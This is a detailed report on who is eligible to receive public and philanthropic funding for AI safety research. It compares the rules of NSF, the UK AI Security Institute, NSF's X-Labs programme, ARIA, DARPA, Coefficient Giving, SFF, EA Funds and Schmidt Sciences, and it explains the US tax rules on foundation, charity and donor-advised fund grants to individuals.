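# Who can receive public and philanthropic money for AI safety research

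## Eligibility rules and the funders that set them

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems reliable, secure and under human control. Government agencies and philanthropic donors fund much of the research done outside AI companies, and each has rules about whom it can fund. In this report, an eligibility rule is a condition that an applicant must meet before anyone considers the merit of the proposal.

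A researcher who works alone, with no employer that could receive a grant, may be eligible to apply to one funder but not another with the same proposal. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) cannot fund this person directly, because *Chapter I* of its proposal guide, which covers who may apply, excludes "unaffiliated individuals". EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, invites individuals as well as new and established organisations to apply to its new Transformative AI Fund.

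### The main funders

NSF is a US federal agency that supports research across most of science and engineering and runs no laboratories of its own. According to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)*, NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals in fiscal year 2024 and make over 12,900 awards, only some of them for AI safety.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its largest grant programme so far, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Applications are closed. AISI thinks a similar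 programme is unlikely in 2026, but it expects to run other academic grants.

Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) operates at the largest scale. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for people starting AI safety organisations lists awards from $200,000 to $200 million or more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website that organises grant rounds and publishes recommendations, while other bodies pay out the money. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, is the donor for its 2026 rounds, which SFF estimates will distribute $20–40 million, some of it for climate and animal welfare.

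EA Funds makes much smaller awards, typically below $150,000. Its Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, averaging a little over $40,000. Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly backs established researchers. Its 2026 call on trustworthy AI offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1–5 million or more in another. In October 2026, it also named 28 new fellows in its AI2050 programme.

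### Eligibility, selection and the decision not to apply

AISI checks eligibility before it judges merit. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to complete an Eligibility Statement before they can describe their research. In it, they confirm that their organisation is an academic institution, a non-profit or a company, that they have authority to start an application on its behalf, and that they will supply what AISI needs for background checks. AISI then screens out ineligible applicants before reviewers assess whether the project is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Those five standards are selection criteria, which a funder uses to choose among eligible proposals.

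A career changer with a suitable employer but little research experience can apply to the Alignment Project. AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would assess such applicants case by case and would be less likely to approve those without evidence of relevant work. If few career changers won grants, the cause could well be selection rather than eligibility, in which case looser eligibility rules would not help them.

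Funders do not use the word "eligible" consistently. SFF guarantees an application a place in its main grant round only if the applicant has already received a Speculation Grant, a faster award that trusted individuals approve on a rolling basis. SFF calls this a condition of eligibility, but it is really an early stage of selection on merit, because those individuals weigh the request against SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning. SFF says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, but that figure does not show how many requests for Speculation Grants failed. Some NSF competitions have a similar step, in which an unfavourable review of a short preliminary proposal makes the organisation ineligible to submit a full one.

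Some people who could apply also decide not to, which this report calls self-exclusion. Payment terms are a likely cause. When AISI launched an earlier programme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025, it planned to pay grantees only after they completed their projects, so they would have had to cover months of salaries themselves. Three months later, after feedback from potential applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments "to ease cash flow constraints, particularly for smaller organisations", and to let a wider range of teams take part. This is fairly good evidence that the old terms discouraged some teams, but it doesn't show how many, since AISI published no count and a funder's records don't include teams that never apply. EA Funds similarly argues that people who cannot secure funding in time may choose a PhD or a safer job. That is plausible, although EA Funds offers no data for it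 and is raising money on the promise of quick decisions.

A list of grantees does not by itself show whether a small laboratory missing from it was ineligible, was rejected on merit or never applied.

### Grants, gifts, contracts and equity

The type of funding an applicant can receive also varies. A grant supports work that the recipient has proposed, under agreed conditions, while under a contract the funder buys a service or product that it has specified. AISI's grants come with a funding agreement that covers reports, deliverables, monitoring and a payment schedule.

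Gifts usually require the least paperwork. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that a gift needs only a simple letter, whereas a grant needs an agreement signed by both parties, with clauses such as governing law, intellectual property and indemnification. Schmidt Sciences prefers gifts for that reason, but it still attaches conditions to them. It funds multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, and each further gift depends on the progress that the team describes in its annual narrative and financial report. When AISI told applicants that its grants were distinct from an "unrestricted gift", it meant a gift with fewer conditions than these.

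Universities and non-profits in the Alignment Project typically receive grants, while companies may receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business. SFF decides case by case whether a company gets an investment or a "non-dilutive" grant, which leaves its ownership unchanged. A founder who wants to keep full ownership therefore needs to know what form the funding would take, as well as whether companies may apply.

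The recipient is usually an organisation, even when one person had the idea and will do most of the work. The host institution signs the agreement, receives the money and is accountable for it. The principal investigator (PI) is the named person who leads the project. If the lead applicant moves to another university during an AISI-funded project, AISI terminates the agreement with the old university, and the money does not transfer to the new one.

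When a project involves several institutions, Schmidt Sciences prefers to send the whole award to the lead PI's institution, which then passes parts of it, called subawards, to partners that do some of the work. The lead institution has to manage those partners and review their reports, and it may let them make further subawards. AISI also pays only the lead institution, which bears the risks of the collaborators it has chosen.

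Part of any award may go to indirect costs, which are expenses shared across projects, such as rent, administration and computer servers. Schmidt Sciences caps these at 10% of the total award, or about 11 cents for every dollar of direct research spending. An institution with higher overheads must cover the difference from other funds or decline the money, so the cap may deter some eligible institutions.

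### Law, policy and the individual call

An eligibility rule can come from the law, a funder's general policy or a single call for proposals, and NSF has rules of all three kinds. The Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200) sets the legal rules on accounting, costs and audit for US federal grants. NSF's proposal guide implements these rules and adds the agency's own categories of eligible organisation. *About the PAPPG*, from Washington University in St. Louis, explains that the Uniform Guidance applies to anything the guide and NSF's grant conditions do not cover. An individual call can be stricter than the guide, for instance by limiting how many proposals one organisation may submit, or more generous, by allowing applications from companies that NSF would otherwise fund only in special cases.

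In Britain, the Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how much small-scale public subsidy an "enterprise" can receive. An enterprise that has received more than £315,000 of this subsidy within three fiscal years may be ineligible for an AISI grant. Whether an organisation counts as an enterprise depends on what it does. AISI gives the example of a research body that sells AI models, which may count as an enterprise, while a university that does fundamental research without commercial sales does not.

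AISI's other eligibility limits have changed from call to call. The programme described in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) funded only organisations based in the UK. The Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in the UK and abroad, according to AISI's *Grants*. It closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government notice on Contracts Finder (2025). The Alignment Project then admitted companies as well. AISI invited foreign institutions within a year of its UK-only call, so the earlier limit looks like a choice about one programme rather than a legal bar.

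Philanthropic funders' rules have the same layers, starting with charity law. Schmidt Sciences has to establish that a foreign recipient qualifies for charitable funding under US law, but it chose to accept that assessment from only one outside service, NGOsource, and to cap indirect costs at 10%. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation issued a call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The call applies the cap only to the projects that Schmidt Sciences pays for, which shows that the cap is Schmidt Sciences' own rule.

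An applicant who knows which layer a rule belongs to can tell who could change it. Programme staff can drop a condition from the next call but cannot waive a statute.

A call's wording can also be looser than its conditions for payment. Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI call invites "individual researchers", but its FAQ limits this to researchers at universities or research institutions and requires the recipient to hold US charitable status or an equivalent. An organisation without that status can apply if it obtains it by the final stage of selection. The joint call does accept proposals from independent researchers, who have no employer that could receive the grant. If they win, they must find an eligible non-profit or a fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that receives and manages money for a person or project without charitable status) before the funding becomes final. SFF requires an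 agreement with a sponsor before the application is submitted, which is harder for applicants because they have to persuade a sponsor without having won a grant.

### What the rules ask of an applicant

Most eligibility rules concern the recipient's legal status, its location, whether it can account for the money, and who may lead the work.

Funders classify applicants by legal form, such as individual, university, charity or company, and the form they require can depend on the size of the award. Coefficient Giving will give its smallest awards to founders who have not yet set up an organisation, but it expects a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor for awards of $2 million or more. Funders also use each other's definitions. AISI counts an institution as academic if it is eligible for funding from its country's main research funder, so an American university qualifies for British money by being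 eligible for grants from NSF or the National Institutes of Health.

Rules about location usually concern the organisation's country, not the researcher's nationality. AISI does not restrict applicants by nationality. NSF rarely funds foreign organisations directly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals and organisations worldwide. However, Coefficient Giving warns founders outside the US that payment can take longer and that extra requirements may apply.

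Funders' accounting requirements vary widely. AISI verifies an applicant's legal registration and financial viability, and pays for staff time only where a full audit trail supports it. SFF asks a company to be incorporated and have a bank account. It has no reporting requirements of its own, though the body that pays the grant may set some.

AISI requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host institution for the whole funding period. Most PhD students have no such contract, so they can collaborate on a project but not lead it. At NSF, researchers usually initiate a proposal and their employer officially submits it. Schmidt Sciences lets companies join a project as partners but not lead one.

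How an applicant can become eligible depends on which of these conditions they fail. A PhD student at an eligible university already has a suitable host and needs only an employed colleague on the team to act as lead applicant. An independent researcher has to find an organisation willing to receive the money and take responsibility for it.

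## Which organisations government programmes can pay

NSF's proposal guide lists who may apply for funding, and its rules apply to every NSF competition unless the competition's own call changes them. Universities and research non-profits can normally apply. Companies can apply in some circumstances, and individuals without an employer can apply only for certain fellowships.

### NSF's categories

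Colleges and universities qualify if they hold US accreditation and have a campus in the country. Two-year community colleges are eligible on the same terms as large research universities. Each institution applies on behalf of its faculty, so enrolment at an eligible university does not entitle a student to lead a project. NSF discourages graduate students from submitting research proposals and suggests that they work as research assistants to faculty. Some NSF divisions fund doctoral dissertation research, but a faculty member has to submit the proposal for the student.

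A university that has an agreement with a Confucius Institute (a language and culture centre backed by the Chinese government) cannot receive NSF money unless NSF's director grants a waiver, even if the agreement has nothing to do with the project. The rule comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and appears in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a notice that amended the guide.

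NSF can fund non-profits outside academia, such as independent museums, observatories, research laboratories and professional societies, if they are in the US and directly associated with research or education. The definition sets no minimum age, staff or budget. A two-person non-profit that runs experiments on language models would seem to qualify as a research laboratory, though it would probably find the accounting rules harder to meet than this definition. A group that mainly lobbies for AI legislation would have more trouble showing the link to research. Federally recognised Indian tribes are also eligible, and the 2025 notice extended that category to Alaska Native villages and corporations.

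Eligibility is less certain for companies. NSF says that US-based commercial organisations "may be eligible" if they have strong capabilities in scientific or engineering research or education. It may fund an unsolicited proposal from a company when the project is of special national concern, when special resources are available for the work, or when the project is "especially meritorious". NSF has to judge the proposal to decide whether it meets the last condition, so a company can spend weeks on a proposal without knowing whether NSF will treat it as fundable.

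Companies have safer routes. Some calls name companies as eligible, and NSF especially welcomes joint projects between companies and universities. NSF also runs two programmes for small businesses, SBIR and STTR. A company first submits a short Project Pitch, and it can send a full proposal only if NSF invites one. Each company gets one pitch per deadline. The programmes already used the pitch step before NSF added it to the guide in the 2025 notice.

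Some AI safety research groups are public benefit corporations, which are companies legally committed to a social purpose. Such a group may publish all its work and never intend to make a profit, but it is still legally a for-profit organisation, so it belongs with the companies on NSF's list.

NSF does not normally support researchers employed by other federal agencies or by federally funded research and development centres, which include most of the US national laboratories. It makes exceptions for special projects, international programmes and some conference travel, but an NSF programme officer has to agree in advance that one applies. A laboratory scientist who also holds a university faculty post can apply through the university. State and local governments may apply only where a call allows it, and foreign organisations rarely receive money directly.

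### Why NSF does not pay individuals

The exclusion covers unaffiliated people living in the US and unaffiliated US citizens anywhere. NSF's stated reason is that recipients of federal funds must be able to show that they can comply fully with the federal rules in the Uniform Guidance. NSF "strongly encouraged" individuals to affiliate with an organisation that can.

This argument concerns bookkeeping rather than the person's ability to do the research. It also presumes that no individual can meet the federal rules. Even a researcher who has hired a good accountant gets no chance to show otherwise, although a new non-profit with two staff does. NSF cites the general duty to comply with the Uniform Guidance, but no clause that forbids payments to individuals, and concludes that individuals as a class should apply through someone else.

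This rule has a reasonable defence. NSF evaluates tens of thousands of proposals a year, and examining each lone applicant's finances would take a lot of staff time for what would often be small awards. An organisation can also appoint a new project leader if the first one falls ill or leaves, and it will usually still exist when auditors ask for records. So the rule probably screens out some real risk, but it is a crude proxy for risk when the applicant is an experienced researcher asking for a year's salary and some computing time.

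NSF already makes one exception by not counting applicants to its postdoctoral fellowship competitions as unaffiliated individuals. The exception is a matter of definition, and NSF does not claim in its guide that these applicants have accounting systems that other individuals lack. NSF can evidently run a programme that takes proposals from individuals when it designs the programme to do so. However, postdoctoral fellowships are for people who have completed a doctorate, usually recently, so the exception does not help a software engineer who has taught themselves alignment research.

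To fund other individuals in the same way, NSF would have to stay within federal rules. According to NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), federal regulations prevail wherever the guide conflicts with them. NSF can rewrite its own categories, but doing so would not exempt recipients of ordinary grants from the Uniform Guidance.

### Which edition applies

The edition in force is NSF 24-1, which took effect on 20 May 2024. NSF has amended it with two supplements, the December 2025 notice and another from January 2026. An edition covers proposals submitted while it is current, but each supplement covers all awards made on or after its date, including awards for proposals submitted earlier.

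NSF had planned a new edition of its guide, 26-1, for fiscal year 2026. It deferred this after an executive order required the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that maintains the Uniform Guidance, to rewrite the federal rules. NSF then drafted the Guidance on Financial Assistance to replace the whole guide. In a July presentation, NSF (2026) said it aimed to issue the new guidance for use in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

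The replacement was still a draft in late November. NSF had received more than 3,000 comments on the first version and was taking comments on a revised one until 27 November. In comments sent on 24 November, FASEB (2026), a federation of biological and biomedical research societies, thanked NSF for removing language that followed the proposed changes to the Uniform Guidance. NSF now intends to deal with those changes only after the government adopts them.

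Anyone planning to apply in 2027 should therefore check which guide will be in force when they submit. NSF bases its case for excluding individuals on the Uniform Guidance, so the stricter those federal rules are, the stronger that case is.

### AISI's Challenge Fund

AISI's list of eligible applicants for its Challenge Fund was much shorter. Universities and non-profits in the UK and abroad could apply for grants of up to £200,000. The list did not include researchers without an institution, though AISI did not explicitly exclude them, as NSF does with individuals in its guide.

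Companies were not on AISI's list either, although NSF funds them in some cases. A university in Canada or India could apply directly to the Challenge Fund but rarely to NSF. A small American non-profit could apply to both programmes, while a British AI safety start-up could not apply directly to either.

AISI checked eligibility in the first of two application stages, so an ineligible organisation would spend time only on the first forms. These were an Eligibility Statement and a short expression of interest, and AISI planned to respond to them within two to four weeks. Each shortlisted team then spent about two weeks developing its expression of interest into a full application with an AISI researcher, called a Research Sponsor. AISI aimed to decide within four weeks after that, so a successful applicant could have an answer in about ten weeks.

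AISI also wanted research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is better understood as a selection criterion than as an eligibility rule, because AISI could apply it only by looking at the particular project. It could count against a well-funded laboratory of an eligible type, since the laboratory might do the work anyway.

Although only universities and non-profits could apply, AISI received over a hundred applications from the UK and other countries in the first three months.

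AISI selected 20 projects for its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants. Across that scheme, the Challenge Fund and the later Alignment Project, AISI changed its position once on foreign applicants and once on companies, but it always required that an organisation receive the money.

### The UK subsidy limit

An organisation of the right type may still exceed the UK's limit on exempt small subsidies. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public body must normally assess a subsidy to an enterprise against a set of principles, including whether it is proportionate and how it would affect competition. The Act waives most of these requirements for small amounts, which it calls minimal financial assistance, up to a total of £315,000 per enterprise across the current financial year and the two before it.

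A public body can lawfully give an enterprise more than that, but must then carry out the full assessment. AISI told applicants they may be ineligible if they were over the limit, which suggests that it preferred to keep its grants within the exemption.

The limit covers minimal financial assistance from all public bodies together, so an applicant has to add up what it has received elsewhere. For example, an enterprise that has received £200,000 of this assistance from a regional innovation scheme could receive only another £115,000 in the same three years. A £200,000 award from AISI would take it over the limit.

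The limit applies only to enterprises, so it usually doesn't affect universities and charities. An organisation counts as an enterprise only to the extent that it offers goods or services on a market. A charity that publishes free safety research and also sells model evaluations to AI companies may therefore be an enterprise for its evaluation work. Many small safety organisations earn some money from consultancy, and they would benefit from keeping separate accounts for it before they apply.

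### X-Labs and other transaction agreements

In May 2026, NSF opened a programme to fund X-Labs, which are independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs working on specific scientific problems. The programme sets aside most of NSF's usual eligibility categories, and NSF announced up to $1.5 billion for it over the next decade. NSF described it as a commitment to research "outside of traditional institutions". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, encouraged all other federal research agencies to follow.

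NSF could do this because it funds X-Labs through other transaction agreements, which a 2022 statute allows it to sign. NSF normally pays for research through grants and cooperative agreements, which count as financial assistance and are subject to the Uniform Guidance. Federal agencies normally buy things through procurement contracts, which follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Other transaction agreements are neither financial assistance nor standard procurement contracts, and NSF negotiates many of their terms with each team.

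The Uniform Guidance does not automatically apply to an agreement of this kind, although NSF can write similar conditions into it. NSF's stated reason for limiting ordinary grants to certain recipients is therefore much weaker here, so the eligibility text is brief: "Any domestic responsible entity may submit proposals". In US procurement, a "responsible" supplier is one with the finances, capacity and record of integrity to do the job. Universities, non-profits and companies can all apply on the same terms, and a company does not have to show that its project is of special national concern.

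NSF will not pay individuals. It will sign each agreement with a single lead organisation, which must have registered in the federal government's supplier database before it submits a proposal. The lead organisation can bring in subcontractors, but NSF has no contract with them. An independent researcher could join a team or found an organisation to lead one.

X-Labs is therefore good evidence that NSF can drop its preference for universities and non-profits over companies when it uses another funding instrument. It is less clear whether NSF could also drop its requirement that the recipient be an organisation, because it has not tried.

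The table compares the three sets of rules for an applicant that wants to lead a project.

| Applicant | NSF's general policy | AISI's Challenge Fund (closed) | NSF X-Labs, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US university | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| US research non-profit | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| US company | In some circumstances | Not invited | Eligible |
| UK university | Rarely | Eligible | Not eligible |
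| Person with no organisation | Only for postdoctoral fellowships | Not invited | Not eligible |

### The autonomy test

X-Labs funding comes in phases. Phase 0 is for preparation and pays up to $1.5 million. NSF's solicitation gives its length as 9 to 12 months, while University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, a summary for the university's researchers, gives 9 months, with the review for the next phase starting after 7. Phase 1 is open only to teams that have been through Phase 0. It lasts about 24 to 36 months and pays up to $50 million a year. Strong teams may then continue to a Phase 2 of no fixed length, and NSF may add a Phase 3.

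The maximum award for a 36-month Phase 1 is $150 million, a tenth of the programme's total funding. NSF can therefore support only a few teams unless most awards are far below the cap.

The eligibility rules get stricter as the money increases. To enter Phase 1, a team must pass NSF's Autonomy Factor Test. It must be able to make research and partnership decisions in days, and to spend money, hire staff, set salaries and change its technical approach without asking a parent institution. It must own the intellectual property it produces. If it has a board, it cannot share that board with a parent institution.

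Few ordinary university laboratories could qualify for Phase 1 of an X-Lab. American universities commonly own their employees' inventions and run hiring and contracts through central offices. That control could rule a team out, although a researcher needs such an institution to apply for a standard NSF grant. NSF does not exclude universities by name, and a university centre with enough independence might still qualify, but NSF reserves the right to judge how a team works in practice.

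NSF accepts teams that are not yet independent. During Phase 0, an existing organisation can host the team and sign the agreement while the team sets up its own governance. The team may later move to a different lead organisation, and NSF can transfer the agreement or issue a new one without another competition if the mission, milestones and senior staff stay substantially the same. This makes leaving a host much easier than it is under AISI's Alignment Project, where funding ends if the lead applicant changes university.

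The host organisation still has considerable power over which proposals reach NSF. An organisation can lead no more than two proposals for each topic, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, so the university holds an internal competition to choose them. For an NSF deadline of 7 January 2027, researchers had to apply internally by 19 October 2026. For an earlier topic, the university asked teams to explain why it was the right organisation to host them. A university team can therefore meet all of NSF's rules and still be unable to apply because its university chose two other teams. A small independent non-profit with only one idea does not need an internal competition.

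A small group may find other requirements hard to meet. NSF expects a team's senior staff to work on the X-Lab full-time by the start of Phase 1 unless it agrees otherwise, so those with academic jobs would usually have to leave or suspend them. It pays when a team completes agreed milestones, so the team needs some working capital. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot serve as senior staff.

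Some rules were unsettled when the first teams applied. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported that NSF staff answered most webinar questions about eligibility, intellectual property and selection by saying that it depends and that they would work it out with each team. NSF had not yet written the criteria for Phase 1, although proposals for one topic were due on 24 July. Negotiable terms help applicants who know how to negotiate with a federal agency, but a first-time applicant may find a fixed list easier to plan around, even if it is less generous. NSF has since updated the funding opportunity, so later applicants will need the new version.

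### Whether X-Labs covers AI safety

A team can apply only under a topic that NSF has announced, and none of the five so far is about AI safety. The first two topics, announced in May 2026, were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and quantum systems. The last three for the year, added in September, were AI for physical systems (since renamed "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems"), the link between the sequence and function of proteins and genomes, and computing near the physical limits of energy efficiency.

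That topic, which covers robots and other systems that sense and act in the physical world, comes closest. The University of Colorado Boulder lists, among other examples, training data that prepare such systems for varied real settings, including interactions with people. A team working on robot reliability might fit a proposal to this description, but a team studying deception in language models would struggle to.

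Even under a more suitable topic, some safety work would fall outside the programme. NSF rules out proposals whose main purpose is to build a testbed, proposals whose only challenges are non-technical, and work on technologies that already attract substantial investment from industry or venture capital. The first rule could exclude a platform for evaluating AI models, and the second would exclude most research on AI governance. The third rule's effect on safety research is less clear. Investors have put enormous sums into language models and far less into methods for checking them, so the effect would depend on which of the two NSF treated as the technology.

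NSF also asked the public to suggest future topics by 30 October 2026, which could lead to a topic on AI safety. The eligibility rules would not need to change, since an American safety non-profit or company can already apply as a domestic responsible entity.

As of 3 December 2026, NSF's X-Labs page listed no selected teams, although the deadlines for the first two topics had passed in July, so it is too early to know whether the broader rules will bring in new kinds of organisation. Universities have dedicated offices for preparing federal proposals and could win most of the early places, even though the rules were written to attract other kinds of organisation.

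NSF may test other arrangements. In October 2026, it announced an Office of Metascience, which will study how researchers respond to new ways of reviewing and funding research. An experiment with small awards to individuals would fit that description, though NSF did not propose one in the announcement.

### ARIA, DARPA and public money for individuals

Two other agencies accept a wider range of applicants. One, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds ambitious research that other public funders might consider too risky. Its calls for Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, have been open to individuals as well as universities, companies and charities. This suggests that government funding is not inherently limited to institutions.

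The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has long used standard wording in its calls that allows all responsible sources capable of meeting the government's needs to submit a proposal. This lets companies apply on the same terms as universities and does not exclude individuals as a class. A person applying alone would still have to persuade DARPA that they could carry out and account for the work, which is difficult for the large technical projects it tends to fund. DARPA has also had the power to use other transaction agreements since 1989, decades before X-Labs.

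Prizes avoid much of this difficulty, because the agency pays for a result and does not need to supervise how the winner spends money. The main US statute on federal prize competitions expressly allows individuals to win if they are citizens or permanent residents. A company or other private entity must be incorporated in the US and have its primary place of business there. Because the money arrives after the work, an independent researcher who cannot afford six months without pay may be unable to compete, even though they are eligible.

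Fellowships pay people while they work, but most also involve an institution. For example, a student applies in their own name for NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, and NSF sends the money to the university, which pays the student's stipend. The student can choose where to study and depends less on any one professor's grant, but has to enrol in a graduate programme to use the award.

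## Whom philanthropic funders can pay

Large donors usually give through a legal vehicle, such as a private foundation, a public charity or a donor-advised fund, and US tax law has different rules for each. Depending on the vehicle, it may be unable to pay a researcher who has no employer, or may need the tax authorities' approval to do so.

Suppose a software engineer in the US has left their job and asks for $60,000 to spend a year testing ways to detect deception in language models. They plan to publish the results. A donor wants to fund the work.

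### Private foundations

A private foundation is a charity that typically gets its money from one person, family or company. An example is the Good Ventures Foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Section 4945 of the US tax code puts a penalty tax on private foundations' "taxable expenditures". These include grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes, unless the foundation meets certain conditions.

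These conditions appear in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. First, the foundation must choose recipients on an objective and non-discriminatory basis, using a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. Second, the grant must be a scholarship or fellowship, a prize, or money for a purpose such as producing a report or improving the recipient's scientific skills. The engineer's project easily meets the second condition because it ends in a published report, but the donor will have difficulty with the selection procedure.

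The foundation applies for approval on Form 8940. It has to show that it will choose recipients from a group large enough to count as a charitable class, and that its criteria relate to the purpose of the grants. Nobody who selects the recipients should be in a position to benefit from the choice. A foundation that wants to pay an engineer whom its founder met at a conference would struggle to meet these requirements. It would probably have to open a programme for independent safety researchers and judge the engineer against the other applicants.

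If the IRS does not reply within 45 days, the foundation can treat its procedure as approved. If the IRS later rejects the procedure, then under a 1981 IRS ruling the foundation can finish paying fixed-sum grants it awarded in the meantime, but it owes tax on any renewals. So it could pay the engineer the remaining instalments of the $60,000, but it would owe tax if it renewed the grant for a second year.

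IRS approval covers the foundation's whole system for making grants to individuals. The IRS does not require a new application for each later programme if the procedures stay much the same, so most of the work comes at the start. That work is minor for a foundation that plans fifty such grants a year, but one considering its first may decide that a single $60,000 project doesn't justify it.

The IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants* also requires the foundation to get a progress report at least once a year and to investigate if one does not arrive. The foundation must keep a record of how it evaluated each candidate and of any relationship it has with the recipient.

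If the foundation paid the engineer the $60,000 grant without an approved procedure, it would owe a tax of 20%, or $12,000. According to the IRS, a manager who knowingly agreed to the payment without reasonable cause would owe 5%, or $3,000. If the foundation failed to correct the mistake in time, it would owe another 100%, bringing its own tax to $72,000.

A foundation with no approved procedure could still hire the engineer as a consultant, since fees for helping a foundation plan or evaluate its own work do not count as grants. Such fees could cover a review of its AI safety grants, but probably not the engineer's own research. In an older training text, the IRS treats money for writing a book as a grant if the author is not providing services to the foundation, and independent research looks similar.

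The foundation could instead give the $60,000 to an organisation that runs its own fellowships. The IRS does not treat this as a grant to an individual if the foundation has not earmarked the money for a named person and the organisation chooses the fellows completely independently. The foundation may have good reason to expect that the engineer will benefit, but it cannot reserve a place for them. If a public charity supervises the project, the foundation may even suggest the engineer, as long as the charity actually controls the selection.

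### Expenditure responsibility

The engineer could also set up an organisation to receive the grant. If that organisation were a company or an informal group without charitable status, the foundation would not need an approved procedure for individuals, but it would have to exercise expenditure responsibility. This means making the checks required of a private foundation when it funds an organisation that is not a public charity. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes these checks.

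The foundation starts with an inquiry into the organisation and its managers, which must be thorough enough to assure a reasonable person that the organisation will use the money properly. Larger or longer grants require a more thorough inquiry. Under the rules, the inquiry covers the organisation's history and experience "if any", so a new group can pass.

An officer of the organisation then signs a written commitment. The organisation agrees to repay any money that it does not use for the grant's purpose, report every year on its spending and progress, and open its books to the foundation. It also agrees not to use the money for lobbying or to influence an election. This last promise would not affect the engineer, but it would matter a great deal to a group that campaigns for AI legislation.

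Finally, the foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its annual return. If it fails in any of these duties, the whole grant becomes a taxable expenditure. In one case, a foundation left a grant off its return and added it in an amended return after the deadline, and the IRS still treated the grant as taxable. The IRS is more forgiving when the grantee is at fault. If a grantee diverts the money, the foundation can avoid the tax by suspending further payments and taking reasonable steps to recover it.

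These checks let a foundation legally fund a start-up or an unregistered group, but they take staff time and require the recipient to keep decent accounts. A foundation can skip them for a university or an established public charity, so it has an administrative reason to prefer those grantees even when a newer group has the better proposal.

### Public charities

Section 4945 does not apply to public charities, which usually get their money from many donors. Their grants to individuals instead fall under a shorter standard, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956). It lets charities give money to individuals on "a true charitable basis" if this furthers the charities' purposes and they keep adequate records, including each recipient's name and address and the amount and purpose of each grant.

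A public charity that wanted to fund the engineer would need to determine that the research served its charitable purposes, record why it chose this person and sign an agreement. It wouldn't need the IRS to approve its procedure first. It could also pay a company for charitable work, but it would have to keep control over how the company used the money.

Pooled funds that take donations from the public, such as those of EA Funds, usually belong to public charities. The law makes it easier for public charities than for private foundations to give small grants to individuals, particularly when the funder wants to decide quickly.

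### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity (the "sponsoring organisation"). The donor puts money into the account, normally gets a tax deduction straight away and can recommend grants for years afterwards. The sponsoring organisation owns the money and makes the payments.

These accounts cannot pay the engineer. Section 4966 of the tax code treats any payment from a donor-advised fund to an individual as a taxable distribution (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *United States Code, 2023 Edition*, 2023). The sponsoring organisation would owe $12,000 on a $60,000 grant, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it would owe $3,000. Unlike a private foundation, the sponsoring organisation cannot avoid the tax by getting the IRS to approve a procedure.

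The same charity could therefore pay the engineer from its general funds but not from a donor's account. Congress had some reason to worry that donors could take a deduction and then use these accounts to send the money to friends or relatives. But the tax code addresses that problem separately, with a 125% tax on any significant benefit that donors or people connected to them receive. The ban on paying individuals is much broader and covers even an engineer the donor has never met.

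A fund that awards grants for travel, study and similar purposes through a committee does not count as donor-advised if it meets three conditions. The sponsoring organisation must appoint every committee member, donors and people related to them must not control the committee, and the organisation's board must approve an objective selection procedure in advance. A donor could use such a fund to support a fellowship for independent researchers and have one vote on who receives it, but setting up a committee for a single $60,000 grant would make little sense.

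A donor-advised fund can pay an organisation without charitable status if the sponsoring organisation exercises expenditure responsibility. An engineer who was refused a grant as an individual could therefore form a company and ask again. But many sponsoring organisations have a policy of paying only established charities, and they might see a one-person company as an attempt to get around the ban on grants to individuals.

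It is still uncertain which funds count as donor-advised funds. In November 2023, the Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations to define them in more detail, but had not finalised the regulations by May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*. The Council, a membership body for grantmakers, warns that the proposal could bring more funds into the category. If a pooled fund whose donors help to choose grantees were reclassified, it could lose the ability to pay individuals. The regulations could not remove the ban on donor-advised funds paying individuals, because it is in the statute.

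### Companies and social welfare organisations

Some donors give through a limited liability company (LLC) that they own. The LLC is not a charity, so neither section 4945 nor section 4966 applies to its spending. It could sign an agreement with the engineer and pay the same week. It could also pay a start-up or a lobbying group. A donor could also pay the engineer from their own money, although they would normally have to file a gift tax return for a gift of $60,000.

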